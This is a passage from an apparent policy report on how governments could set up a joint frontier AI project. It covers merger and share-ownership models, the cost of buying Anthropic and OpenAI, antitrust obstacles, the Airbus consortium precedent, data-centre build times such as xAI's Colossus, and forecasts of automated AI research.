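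Two compromises fall between merging everything and leaving the labs alone. A central project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with several companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate, with a central body approving each large step up in capability. The second option would be quicker to start because it needs no merger, and allies could join the approving body without receiving any company's model weights.

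### Admitting allies later

An American project that began alone would have good reasons to stay closed. Its staff would have clearances that most foreigners couldn't get, its data centres would be on American soil, and its contracts would be based on a law about American defence. In *AI 2027*, the United States gives its closest allies limited access to a model in August 2027 but hides how far ahead it is. The allies find out from a leaked memo in October and are furious.

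Allies would have a weaker bargaining position than under MacAskill's plan, where they negotiate before the project starts. Once the United States had pooled its labs, it would need less from its allies, and they would have even less to offer if the project succeeded. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives five months after the merger. By comparison, the ITER partners were deadlocked for 18 months over where to build.

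An ally that accepted a president's promise of future membership would be taking the same risk Britain took in the Manhattan Project. British scientists joined the project after Churchill and Roosevelt reached an agreement in 1943. Three years later, Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing its nuclear secrets, and Britain built its own bomb. Full cooperation didn't resume until 1958.

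Allies could ask for more reliable assurances before the merger. Congress could reserve them a fixed share of the votes and computing time in the law creating the project, and the project could place some of its new chips in their countries from the start.

Forethought has sketched a convention that would take effect when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very short for that, since Intelsat's permanent agreement took more than two years to negotiate. But governments could write most of the membership terms in advance and use the month to settle the rest. The allies would still have to trust the United States to pause once AI reached the agreed levels.

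## Merging companies by purchase or agreement

Labs can also merge if their owners agree. This requires a contract and votes to approve it, but no treaty, and it avoids a court fight over compulsory takeover. The merged company could keep using its chips, staff and models while governments decided on their role. But it would start out privately owned, and governments would have to buy or negotiate a role in it.

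### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes making the shared project a company, either an existing lab or a new one. The company would sell shares worldwide, including to foreign governments, and develop AGI under ordinary company law and any safety rules its home country set.

In Bostrom's main example, an American company called AGI Corp might let any one foreign country own up to 20% of it. Its shares would come in three classes, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Some of the 1,000-vote shares could go to important parties as founder shares.

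AGI Corp could also buy and absorb its competitors. Bostrom expects official backing to make it cheap for the company to raise money for this. The government could agree not to enforce antitrust law, and could give AGI Corp the only licence for frontier development, so labs that refused to sell would have to stop that work. In another version of the model, several companies stay separate and each sells shares widely, which is close to the present situation. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

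The plan requires setting up almost nothing new because an established lab already has a board, a payroll and data centres. Stock exchanges also have routine procedures for selling its shares. Governments could add a treaty later if they managed to agree on one. Bostrom therefore thinks the model "can be implemented immediately".

Anthropic has since shown how quickly a company can raise money this way. It published its plans for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports. The listing and a private sale of shares raised $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is over three times the three-year budget of the proposed CERN for AI. Anthropic had been preparing for longer than those 24 days, but it didn't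 need a vote in any parliament.

Selling shares abroad would create a joint AI project only if a group of governments oversaw the work. They would have to either hold voting shares and agree on how to use them, or sign an agreement with the company. American officials can block foreigners from taking large stakes in sensitive companies or limit their voting rights, so the United States would probably have to relax its rules first.

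### What governments would give up

The home government would keep its power to regulate, including by banning a dangerous product or halting development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom sees this as a kind of dual veto, shared by the company and the government. In exchange for foreign investment, though, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

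Other governments would have less control. They could vote their shares, regulate AI products at home and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory. Bostrom also suggests designing the American data centres to shut down unless enough countries keep sending them signed messages, so that countries acting together could stop a takeover by the United States.

Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation might be too slow if AI improved very rapidly. The company could meet regularly with a government task force, or officials could work inside it. This would restore some public control, but the more say officials had, the less investors could rely on the company's independence.

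Bostrom argues that wide share ownership would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is 0.90 to 0.92. It would be about 0.96 for a national project owned only by Americans, in equal parts, since they are 4.2% of the world's people.

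These figures are about money, but control could be far more concentrated. Suppose AGI Corp had 100,000 shares, of which 100 carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one. The holders of those 100 shares would have 100,000 votes and the other shareholders 99,900, so the owners of 0.1% of the company could run it. A 20% limit on each country's shares wouldn't prevent this, so the limit should apply to votes.

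The model would also make founders and early investors even richer, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks they made the world less safe by racing to build AI. Governments could tax some of the gains, although Bostrom's promises to investors rule out taking most of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would cost

Governments that wanted more control could try to buy the labs outright. Anthropic was valued at almost $2.2 trillion on 3 December 2026, when its shares reached $122.14, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reports that investors are putting money into OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September but found too little interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising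 Continues* (2026).

Buyers usually have to pay more than the current price to persuade owners to sell. The table assumes 30% more.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent value | $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.45 trillion |
| Price with a 30% premium | $2.86 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $4.49 trillion |
| Price of a 1% stake, without the premium | $22 billion | $12.5 billion | $34.5 billion |

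The European CERN for AI would cost €31.5 billion over three years, or about $36 billion if a euro is worth $1.15. Buying the two companies would cost $3.45 trillion even without a premium, almost a hundred times as much. At $244 billion a year, the spending Berg and Ho assumed for a pooled American project, the United States would need 14 years to pay that.

A buyer would also take over the companies' contracts. Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts more broadly and puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to Deutscher, OpenAI has commitments of more than $665 billion. A joint project could use the chips and data centres, but somebody would have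 to pay for them.

The comparison with a public lab is somewhat unfair, because a lab's budget is spent, while a company is an asset the buyer could resell. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash even before its listing. But its profits are small for its price. The revenue and adjusted profit margin that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026 imply earnings of about $7 billion a year. Governments that borrowed $2.2 trillion at 4% would owe $88 billion a year in interest.

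The price of an AI lab reflects the growth investors expect. A public owner that slowed development for safety, or stopped selling models to the public, would lose much of the growth it had paid for. The price can also change faster than a parliament can approve a budget. Anthropic's value rose almost sixfold between February and December 2026.

Companies can avoid the cash problem by paying with their own shares. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged at their recent values, Anthropic's shareholders could own 64% of the combined company and OpenAI's 36%, and no government would need to pay anything. Governments could then buy whatever stake they could afford. This is the cheapest way to carry out Bostrom's plan, but the leaders of both companies would have to agree on terms.

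### Who would have to approve a merger

Anthropic's share structure makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main share classes. Under ordinary Delaware company law, a merger generally needs approval from the board and then a majority of the shareholders' votes, so each holder would have a different role.

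| Holder | Power | Likely role in a merger |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of votes on almost everything | Can pass or block the shareholder vote |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Elects a majority of the board | Its directors can refuse the deal |
| Public shareholders, with Class A shares | At most 49.9% of the votes | Decide only if the founders can't agree |
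| Amazon, Google and other partners, with Class N shares | No votes, except where the law requires them | Usually none as shareholders |

The co-founders vote their special share together. If a majority of them can't agree on a merger, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public vote, so ordinary investors would decide. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's filing, the public "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". The founders lose control only if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days.

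A higher bid might not persuade the co-founders. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $29 billion at the December price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They could do this without losing control of the vote. They would probably care more about who ran the merged lab, and how cautiously, than about another few billion dollars.

The trust is a separate obstacle. The special share has no expiry date and carries no economic rights, so the trustees have no financial stake in it. Before the listing, converting the share into ordinary stock also required the trust's consent, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). However, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

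In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. A government that wanted a merger would therefore need to win over the founders first and the trust's directors second, and could mostly ignore the stock market.

If Anthropic bought OpenAI with new shares and changed nothing else, Anthropic's seven founders would control both companies, because new shares can't dilute their 50.1% of the votes. OpenAI's owners would surely object and demand new voting rules. A joint project would also need new rules, because Bostrom's model spreads votes among many countries, while Anthropic has sold shares in its profits worldwide but kept control in San Francisco.

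### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) contains a promise that sounds like advance consent to a merger. If any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

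This would be of little help in starting a joint lab. A new lab without a frontier model would have much less than an even chance of reaching AGI in two years, so OpenAI could keep competing during the years when the project most needed OpenAI's chips and staff. A project built around another leading lab might meet the condition earlier. But OpenAI could still claim that it was ahead, or that the other project wasn't careful enough, and the charter names no independent judge to decide.

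OpenAI's promise also leaves open how much assistance it would give, which could range from lending a few advisers to handing over every chip and model. OpenAI set no deadline for agreeing on the terms and didn't explain what would happen to its investors, customers and data-centre contracts. A company with over $665 billion of commitments can't easily stop competing unless somebody else pays for them.

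OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 further weakened the promise in practice. Its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. The restructuring kept the general mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It did not formally cancel the promise to assist or make it a duty that another project could enforce. The promise is probably best treated now as an old statement of intent.

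A stock market listing, which OpenAI plans for the first half of 2027, would add shareholders with reasons to object. Bostrom mentions promises to step aside for another project among the things that could complicate a listing. Governments that wanted to rely on OpenAI's promise would do better to negotiate a contract before the listing, with a named judge, a list of what OpenAI would provide and a price.

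### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Even willing companies may not be free to merge or agree to stop competing. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition and restricts agreements between competitors that reduce it. A merger of two leading frontier labs would be an obvious target for antitrust enforcement. If OpenAI kept its promise by making a deal with a competitor, that deal might be a target too.

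In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs may well struggle, because similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement. But a plan to merge labs or close some of them would be a written agreement, so plaintiffs challenging it would have much less to prove.

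Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that safety work needn't wait for one. They may both be right, because much safety work is already legal. Sharing safety test results is very different from agreeing on when to train the next model. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A waiver would matter most for that kind of slowdown.

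According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with meetings and shared tests, but it wouldn't protect a merger, because it only tells companies what officials are likely to do and others could still sue.

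Bostrom's suggestion that the government waive enforcement has the same weakness, because states and private parties can bring their own cases even if the president tells federal lawyers not to challenge a merger. A group of states kept fighting the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint in court after the Justice Department had approved it. The companies won, but the merger, announced in April 2018, wasn't completed until April 2020. Only Congress could reliably rule out such cases, and European regulators could still object.

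Labs also have to keep competing and withhold sensitive plans from each other until a merger is complete, so they couldn't combine their research teams in the first month. That delay would remove much of the speed that makes a merger attractive.

Two existing laws offer partial protection from antitrust liability. A 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition, and lets partners that notify the government limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. A section of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement the government has approved. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Unlike the act's main powers, this section doesn't expire.

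Neither law would clear a full merger, but both could support a joint venture in which the labs worked on one project but stayed separate companies. The labs would still need a good justification for promising not to train frontier models on their own.

### Airbus built aircraft before it was one company

European aircraft makers worked through a consortium for three decades. In December 1970, the French company Aérospatiale and the German group Deutsche Airbus formed Airbus Industrie under French law. Each partner kept its own factories, workers and shareholders. The consortium coordinated the design and sold the aircraft, while the partners built the parts and shipped them to Toulouse for assembly. The Spanish company CASA joined the following year.

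Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, entered service with Air France in May 1974. That was 41 months after the consortium began, but 60 months after the two governments agreed, in May 1969, to build the aircraft. As with Intelsat's first satellite, the partners started work before they had finished setting up the organisation.

A company could take part even after its government had pulled out. Britain left the Airbus project in 1969, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed as a private supplier and made the wings. British Aerospace, which had taken over Hawker Siddeley's business, became a full partner in 1979. An AI lab could likewise contribute chips or researchers while its government is still deciding whether to join.

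The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000, and Airbus became a single company in 2001, 27 years after the A300 entered service. Before the merger, each partner kept its costs secret from the others and earned money by selling parts to the consortium, so Airbus found it hard to know what an aircraft cost or to move work to the cheapest factory. These were good reasons to merge eventually, but they made the aircraft more expensive without preventing the partners from building them together.

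Labs could set up a small joint company to train one model, lend it staff and computing time, and keep selling their own products. Dividing the work would be harder than it was for Airbus, where a wing factory could follow a specification without knowing how its partner built the fuselage. Researchers on a training run need to share methods that their employers consider valuable secrets. One lab would probably have to lead the training while the others supplied chips, data and safety tests.

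The Airbus partners also needed each other, since none of them could easily have competed with Boeing alone. Trailing AI companies in Europe, Canada or South Korea are much closer to that position than Anthropic or OpenAI, which can each continue alone. A consortium of trailing companies could start without buying anyone or getting a leading lab's consent, but it would begin behind the frontier and would not stop the leaders from racing.

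## xAI and the gigawatt data centres

A new lab can sometimes catch up with the leaders. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and xAI had a model near the frontier by early 2025. It had plenty of money and didn't need a treaty or a parliamentary vote, so its record is a fair guide to how fast anyone could build a frontier lab from nothing.

### How xAI caught up

xAI began on rented machines. It trained its Grok 2 model on chips leased from Oracle while it looked for a site of its own. Builders quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. Instead, xAI took over a factory in Memphis, Tennessee, that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. It filled the building with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and named the cluster Colossus.

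The supercomputing engineer Lockwood cites Nvidia as saying that construction took 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. It's unclear exactly when the 122 days ended. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* dates the opening to July 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that only 25,000 H100-equivalents were running on 11 August, and the full 100,000 on 2 September.

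xAI has said it then doubled the cluster in about 92 days, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports. Epoch AI dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000. That was also the day xAI launched Grok 3, so Epoch's date may only show when the company announced the larger cluster.

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, and an early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Votes are a rough measure of ability, but few people doubted afterwards that xAI was close to the leading labs. It had taken about two years. For most of that time xAI had no large data centre of its own, so a joint lab could also hire its staff and train its first models on rented chips.

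### What the 122 days leave out

The famous figure covers only the middle of the project. xAI had already raised billions of dollars and secured its chips, and it didn't have to put up a building.

Electricity was the hardest part to improvise. Introl says the factory came with 15 megawatts (MW) of power. Colossus later used more than 300 MW for about 220,000 chips. At that rate, 15 MW would have run only about 11,000 chips, a ninth of the first cluster. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, approved over 100 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for more grid power.

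The turbines led to a long dispute. Lockwood notes that Memphis had already exceeded national air-quality limits for three years in a row. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center accused xAI of running as many as 35 turbines without an air permit. xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need a permit. That July, about a year after Colossus opened, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

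xAI used the same approach for its next site, Colossus 2. It put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, write that truck-mounted turbines let xAI bypass both the grid and permitting. SpaceX, which has since bought xAI, is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to soothe complaints about noise and partly to house construction workers.

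Governments would find it awkward to copy this. A public project that ignored governments' own environmental rules would invite lawsuits and lose local support, and a joint one would embarrass every member. Governments could instead change the rules openly, which takes longer but would be safer than relying on a disputed exemption.

### How long a gigawatt takes

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that companies could build data centres of this size in two years or less. It studied build times at some of the 13 American sites then in its database, including projects by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

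Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company statements to date three events at each site: the start of land clearing or construction, the first working computers, and total power reaching 1 GW. Where it had no better evidence, it assumed that a building began operating 150 days after its roof was finished. Build times ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

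Many of those dates were projections, and three of the sites have since reached a gigawatt. The table gives the months from the start of land clearing, using Epoch AI's latest estimates.

| Site | Land clearing began | First chips running | About 1 GW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
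| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months |

Total power includes cooling and other equipment. It is usually 20% to 50% higher than IT power, the electricity that the computers use, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had 910 MW of IT power in March 2026 and reached 1,037 MW in October.

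Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the data-centre programme that serves OpenAI. Oracle, which owns the chips there, said on 10 September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates a date of 1 November for the last two, based on how long an earlier building took. Such estimates can be wrong by months. In April, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the power in use at Abilene from 0.6 GW to about 0.3 GW after Oracle disclosed that only two buildings' worth was running.

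Two years was slightly optimistic for the two sites that started on bare land. Colossus 2 took much less time, but it began with an existing building. Even Abilene had an advantage, because a 200 MW substation built in 2022 could power its first two buildings.

Estimates of build time also depend heavily on the starting date. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction at New Carlisle started in September 2024 and the first seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing and gets 16 months for the same buildings.

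SpaceX now appears to build even faster. Knuhtsen and colleagues say one new building at Colossus 2 took about five months and expect another to take four. Both buildings are additions to a site that already has crews, land and power, so their construction times don't show that anyone could open a new gigawatt site as quickly. Other projects are slower. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projected that five more Stargate sites would not reach full size until the last quarter of 2028, although several are larger than Abilene.

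### The slowest steps

Builders can do much of the work at the same time, so the opening date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. A finished hall is useless without electricity, and chips that arrive early lose value in storage.

| Step | Typical or recent time | What government priority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Very short for a suitable factory; months or years for contested land | Offer public land and speed up reviews |
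| Building | 4 to 5 months for SpaceX's newest halls; 13 for Abilene's first | Little, beyond paying for more crews |
| Electricity supply | Often several years for a large new grid connection; months for mobile turbines | Move the site up the queue |
| Transformers and large turbines | Commonly two to four years from order in 2025 | Put the project's orders first |
| Chips | About 3 months to deliver 50,000 to one building, once the supplier has allocated them | Put the project's orders first |
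| Networking and commissioning | 19 days at the first Colossus; about 5 months from finished roof to operation elsewhere | Very little |

Networking means wiring tens of thousands of chips together so they can train one model. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and computers under load. Extra money and government authority help least at this stage, because engineers still have to find and fix faults such as bad cables.

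Governments help most with electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and many other builders plan to do the same. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), companies have planned 177 GW of gas capacity dedicated to American data centres. One gigawatt is under 1% of that, so a government could give a joint site priority without much harm to the others.

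Giving one customer priority doesn't increase the supply of turbines, though. Dwarkesh points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that the makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear would need new factories, which pay off at usual margins only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Advance purchase commitments, like those Forethought suggests for chips, could reduce the risk that demand ends too soon, but they wouldn't help in time for a project's first site.

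Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger amounts of compute take longer to get. A lab that needs a little compute can rent it, one that needs tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate and wait for delivery, and one that needs more still has to wait for new data centres and chip factories. A joint lab could therefore save a lot of time by making its first site small. Crusoe, which built Abilene, sells modules about the size of a shipping container that hold roughly 1 MW of chips and take as little as three months to deploy, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*. At Abilene's density, 50 modules would hold about 24,000 chips, as many as Europe's JUPITER supercomputer.

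Local politics can stop a site. Lordstown in Ohio has banned future data centres, and residents are still fighting the Stargate site in Michigan. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus* reports that Texas has a new moratorium on approving data centres. The Abilene project started in 2024, before the moratorium, but a joint project would now need an exemption to build next door.

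### A one-gigawatt joint site

Suppose the members of a joint project want a new site with 1 GW of total power. Abilene provides a convenient model. It has 1.2 GW of total power, 824 MW of IT power and eight buildings with 50,000 chips each. The chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each is worth about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $31.2 billion, including the chips. Dividing everything by 1.2 gives the joint site:

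- about 690 MW of IT power, with the other 310 MW for cooling and other equipment
- about 333,000 Blackwell chips, or 850,000 H100-equivalents
- a cost of about $26 billion.

If the members meant 1 GW of IT power, they would need about 485,000 chips and $38 billion.

These figures suggest that the 2024 plan for a European CERN for AI included too little electricity, with 470 MW for 400,000 AI chips. Abilene has the same number of chips and needs 824 MW before cooling, at least 75% more.

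Building as cheaply as SpaceX would save the joint project around $5.6 billion, but the project would still have to pay for the chips, which cost far more than the building. A draft of SpaceX's stock market filing put the cost of Colossus 2's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That figure must exclude the chips, because Epoch AI estimates about $38 million per megawatt for the whole site.

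The schedule assumes that the members need six months to choose a site, sign contracts and place orders. At Abilene's pace, the first building would open 22 months after the political decision, and the whole gigawatt would be running after 35. At Colossus 2's pace, the figures would be 14 and 22 months. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the gigawatt would take about four years. Six months is optimistic for governments that must agree, since the ITER partners were deadlocked over two sites for three times as long.

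The project could train its first model before the whole site is finished. Abilene's first building has 127,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less compute than that. The first training run could therefore finish about 23 months after the decision, without the other seven buildings. Those would be useful for experiments, later models and serving users.

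One advantage of opening later is that the chips will be better. Epoch AI projects that Stargate's New Mexico site will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 on 2.2 GW. That is 2.3 million per gigawatt, nearly three times Abilene's figure. A project that ordered all its chips at the start would miss this improvement, so it should probably fill its buildings one at a time.

Competitors will have the new chips too, and their sites are growing quickly. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 already has 1,246 MW of IT power, almost twice what the joint site would have when it opened.

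### Renting or taking chips that already run

Leasing is much faster than building. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the original Colossus, which had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected to have it within the month, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic's chief executive said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but they were growing 80-fold. SpaceX could spare the site because its own lab was moving to Colossus 2.

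Renting chips is expensive. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to the filing quoted in Robonomics' *SpaceX*. That is about $8,400 per chip per month. At the same price, 333,000 chips would cost $2.8 billion a month, so in under ten months the project would have spent as much on rent as it would cost to build its own site. This comparison slightly understates the cost of owning a site, because an owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and repairs.

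A joint lab could rent a smaller cluster of 40,000 chips, which would give it about as much compute as xAI's first cluster, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Renting the chips would cost about $335 million a month, or $7.4 billion over the 22 months until the lab's own first building opened. That is more than a quarter of the cost of the gigawatt site, but it would let the lab start training up to 20 months earlier.

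According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Google's contract has a similar clause that takes effect in 2027. A joint lab renting on similar terms would depend on a competitor that could end its access halfway through a project. The lab should pay extra for a fixed term and ask the host government to guarantee it.

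Requisitioning chips could be cheaper and nearly as quick if the law allowed it, but whether US law does is uncertain. Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. But Anthropic, SpaceX's own lab and the coding company Cursor all use the site, so the government would be taking chips from companies it might also want to recruit. Only the host government could order this, and the other members would have little claim to what it took.

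The joint lab would probably do better to rent a modest cluster immediately and order a new site at the same time. xAI did much the same, renting from Oracle.

### Security and sites in several countries

Fast construction conflicts with strong security. A builder in a hurry uses whatever turbines, batteries and workers are available, but protecting the site from foreign intelligence services means checking all of them. Some protections, such as shielded rooms and separate networks, are also much harder to add to a finished building. If the checks added six months to a project built at Abilene's pace, the first building would open after 28 months instead of 22.

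Rented buildings are less secure because the project can't supervise their construction and may share them with other tenants. The project could use them for early experiments and keep its best models off them until a secure building was ready. This would protect the most valuable secrets, but any delay in finishing the secure building would also delay the first frontier model.

The think tank IFP argues that attackers are more likely to fail if developers build and secure their models in the United States, because American intelligence agencies have more resources and can respond to attacks on American soil. That's plausible for attacks by outsiders, but building there wouldn't reassure allies who are worried about the United States itself. They may accept somewhat weaker protection in exchange for having some of the chips in their own countries.

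Electricity supply shouldn't prevent building a site abroad. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares 30 GW with national power supplies. Scaled down, its figures imply that one gigawatt would take about 0.8% of Japan's generating capacity, 1.7% of France's and 3% of Britain's. Finding that much power at a single location would be harder.

Companies are already building large sites outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's data centre in Johor, Malaysia, grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 490,000 in October 2026. A site at Sines, Portugal, had 32,000 in April 2026, and Epoch expects it to have 470,000 by September 2027, about a year before the EU's first gigafactories are likely to open. A European project might do better to rent part of Sines than to wait for the gigafactories.

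Several sites can go up in parallel, so three don't take three times as long to build as one. But each needs its own land, permits and power, and the whole project is finished only when the last site is. If each of three sites had a 70% chance of opening on time, and the causes of delay were unrelated, the chance of all three opening on time would be only 34%. Planners could avoid much of this risk by making each site useful on its own.

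Training one model across all the sites would be more ambitious. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes Google as the master of training across several data centres, so it is possible. But Google owns its machines and runs them under one management, while a joint project would need three governments to agree before changing anything.

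## Start-up times compared with forecasts of AI progress

A joint project that built at the pace of the Abilene data centre could finish a four-month training run about 26 months after governments decided to start. This estimate allows six months for choosing a site and ordering chips, but no time for a treaty. Some forecasters now expect companies to automate AI research before then. If they're right, most ways of starting a joint lab are too slow to finish a training run before that happens.

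### The newest forecasts

People who disagree about timelines are often talking about different milestones. Automated AI research needs an AI that can do the work of AI researchers, even if it's poor at everything else, so this milestone could arrive before AGI or superintelligence. Automated researchers might then build the other two very quickly, though some people dispute this.

The *AI 2027* group published its latest forecast on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

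- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. It would meet most definitions of AGI.

All the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They tried several methods for dating the Superhuman AI Researcher, including these:

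| Method | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| Run their full model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

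The dates are close together, but the methods rely on much of the same evidence. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say that one assessment of that company influenced them more than anything else. If that assessment is wrong, several of these dates are probably too early.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a year. In January 2026 it forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. These are different milestones, but a government that planned around the January forecast would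 have thought it had about eight years before superintelligence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) repeats the company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. That system would work under human supervision, so it wouldn't have to be as capable as a Superhuman AI Researcher. OpenAI says it has already built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When Sam Altman described the 2028 goal in October 2025, he warned that the company might miss it.

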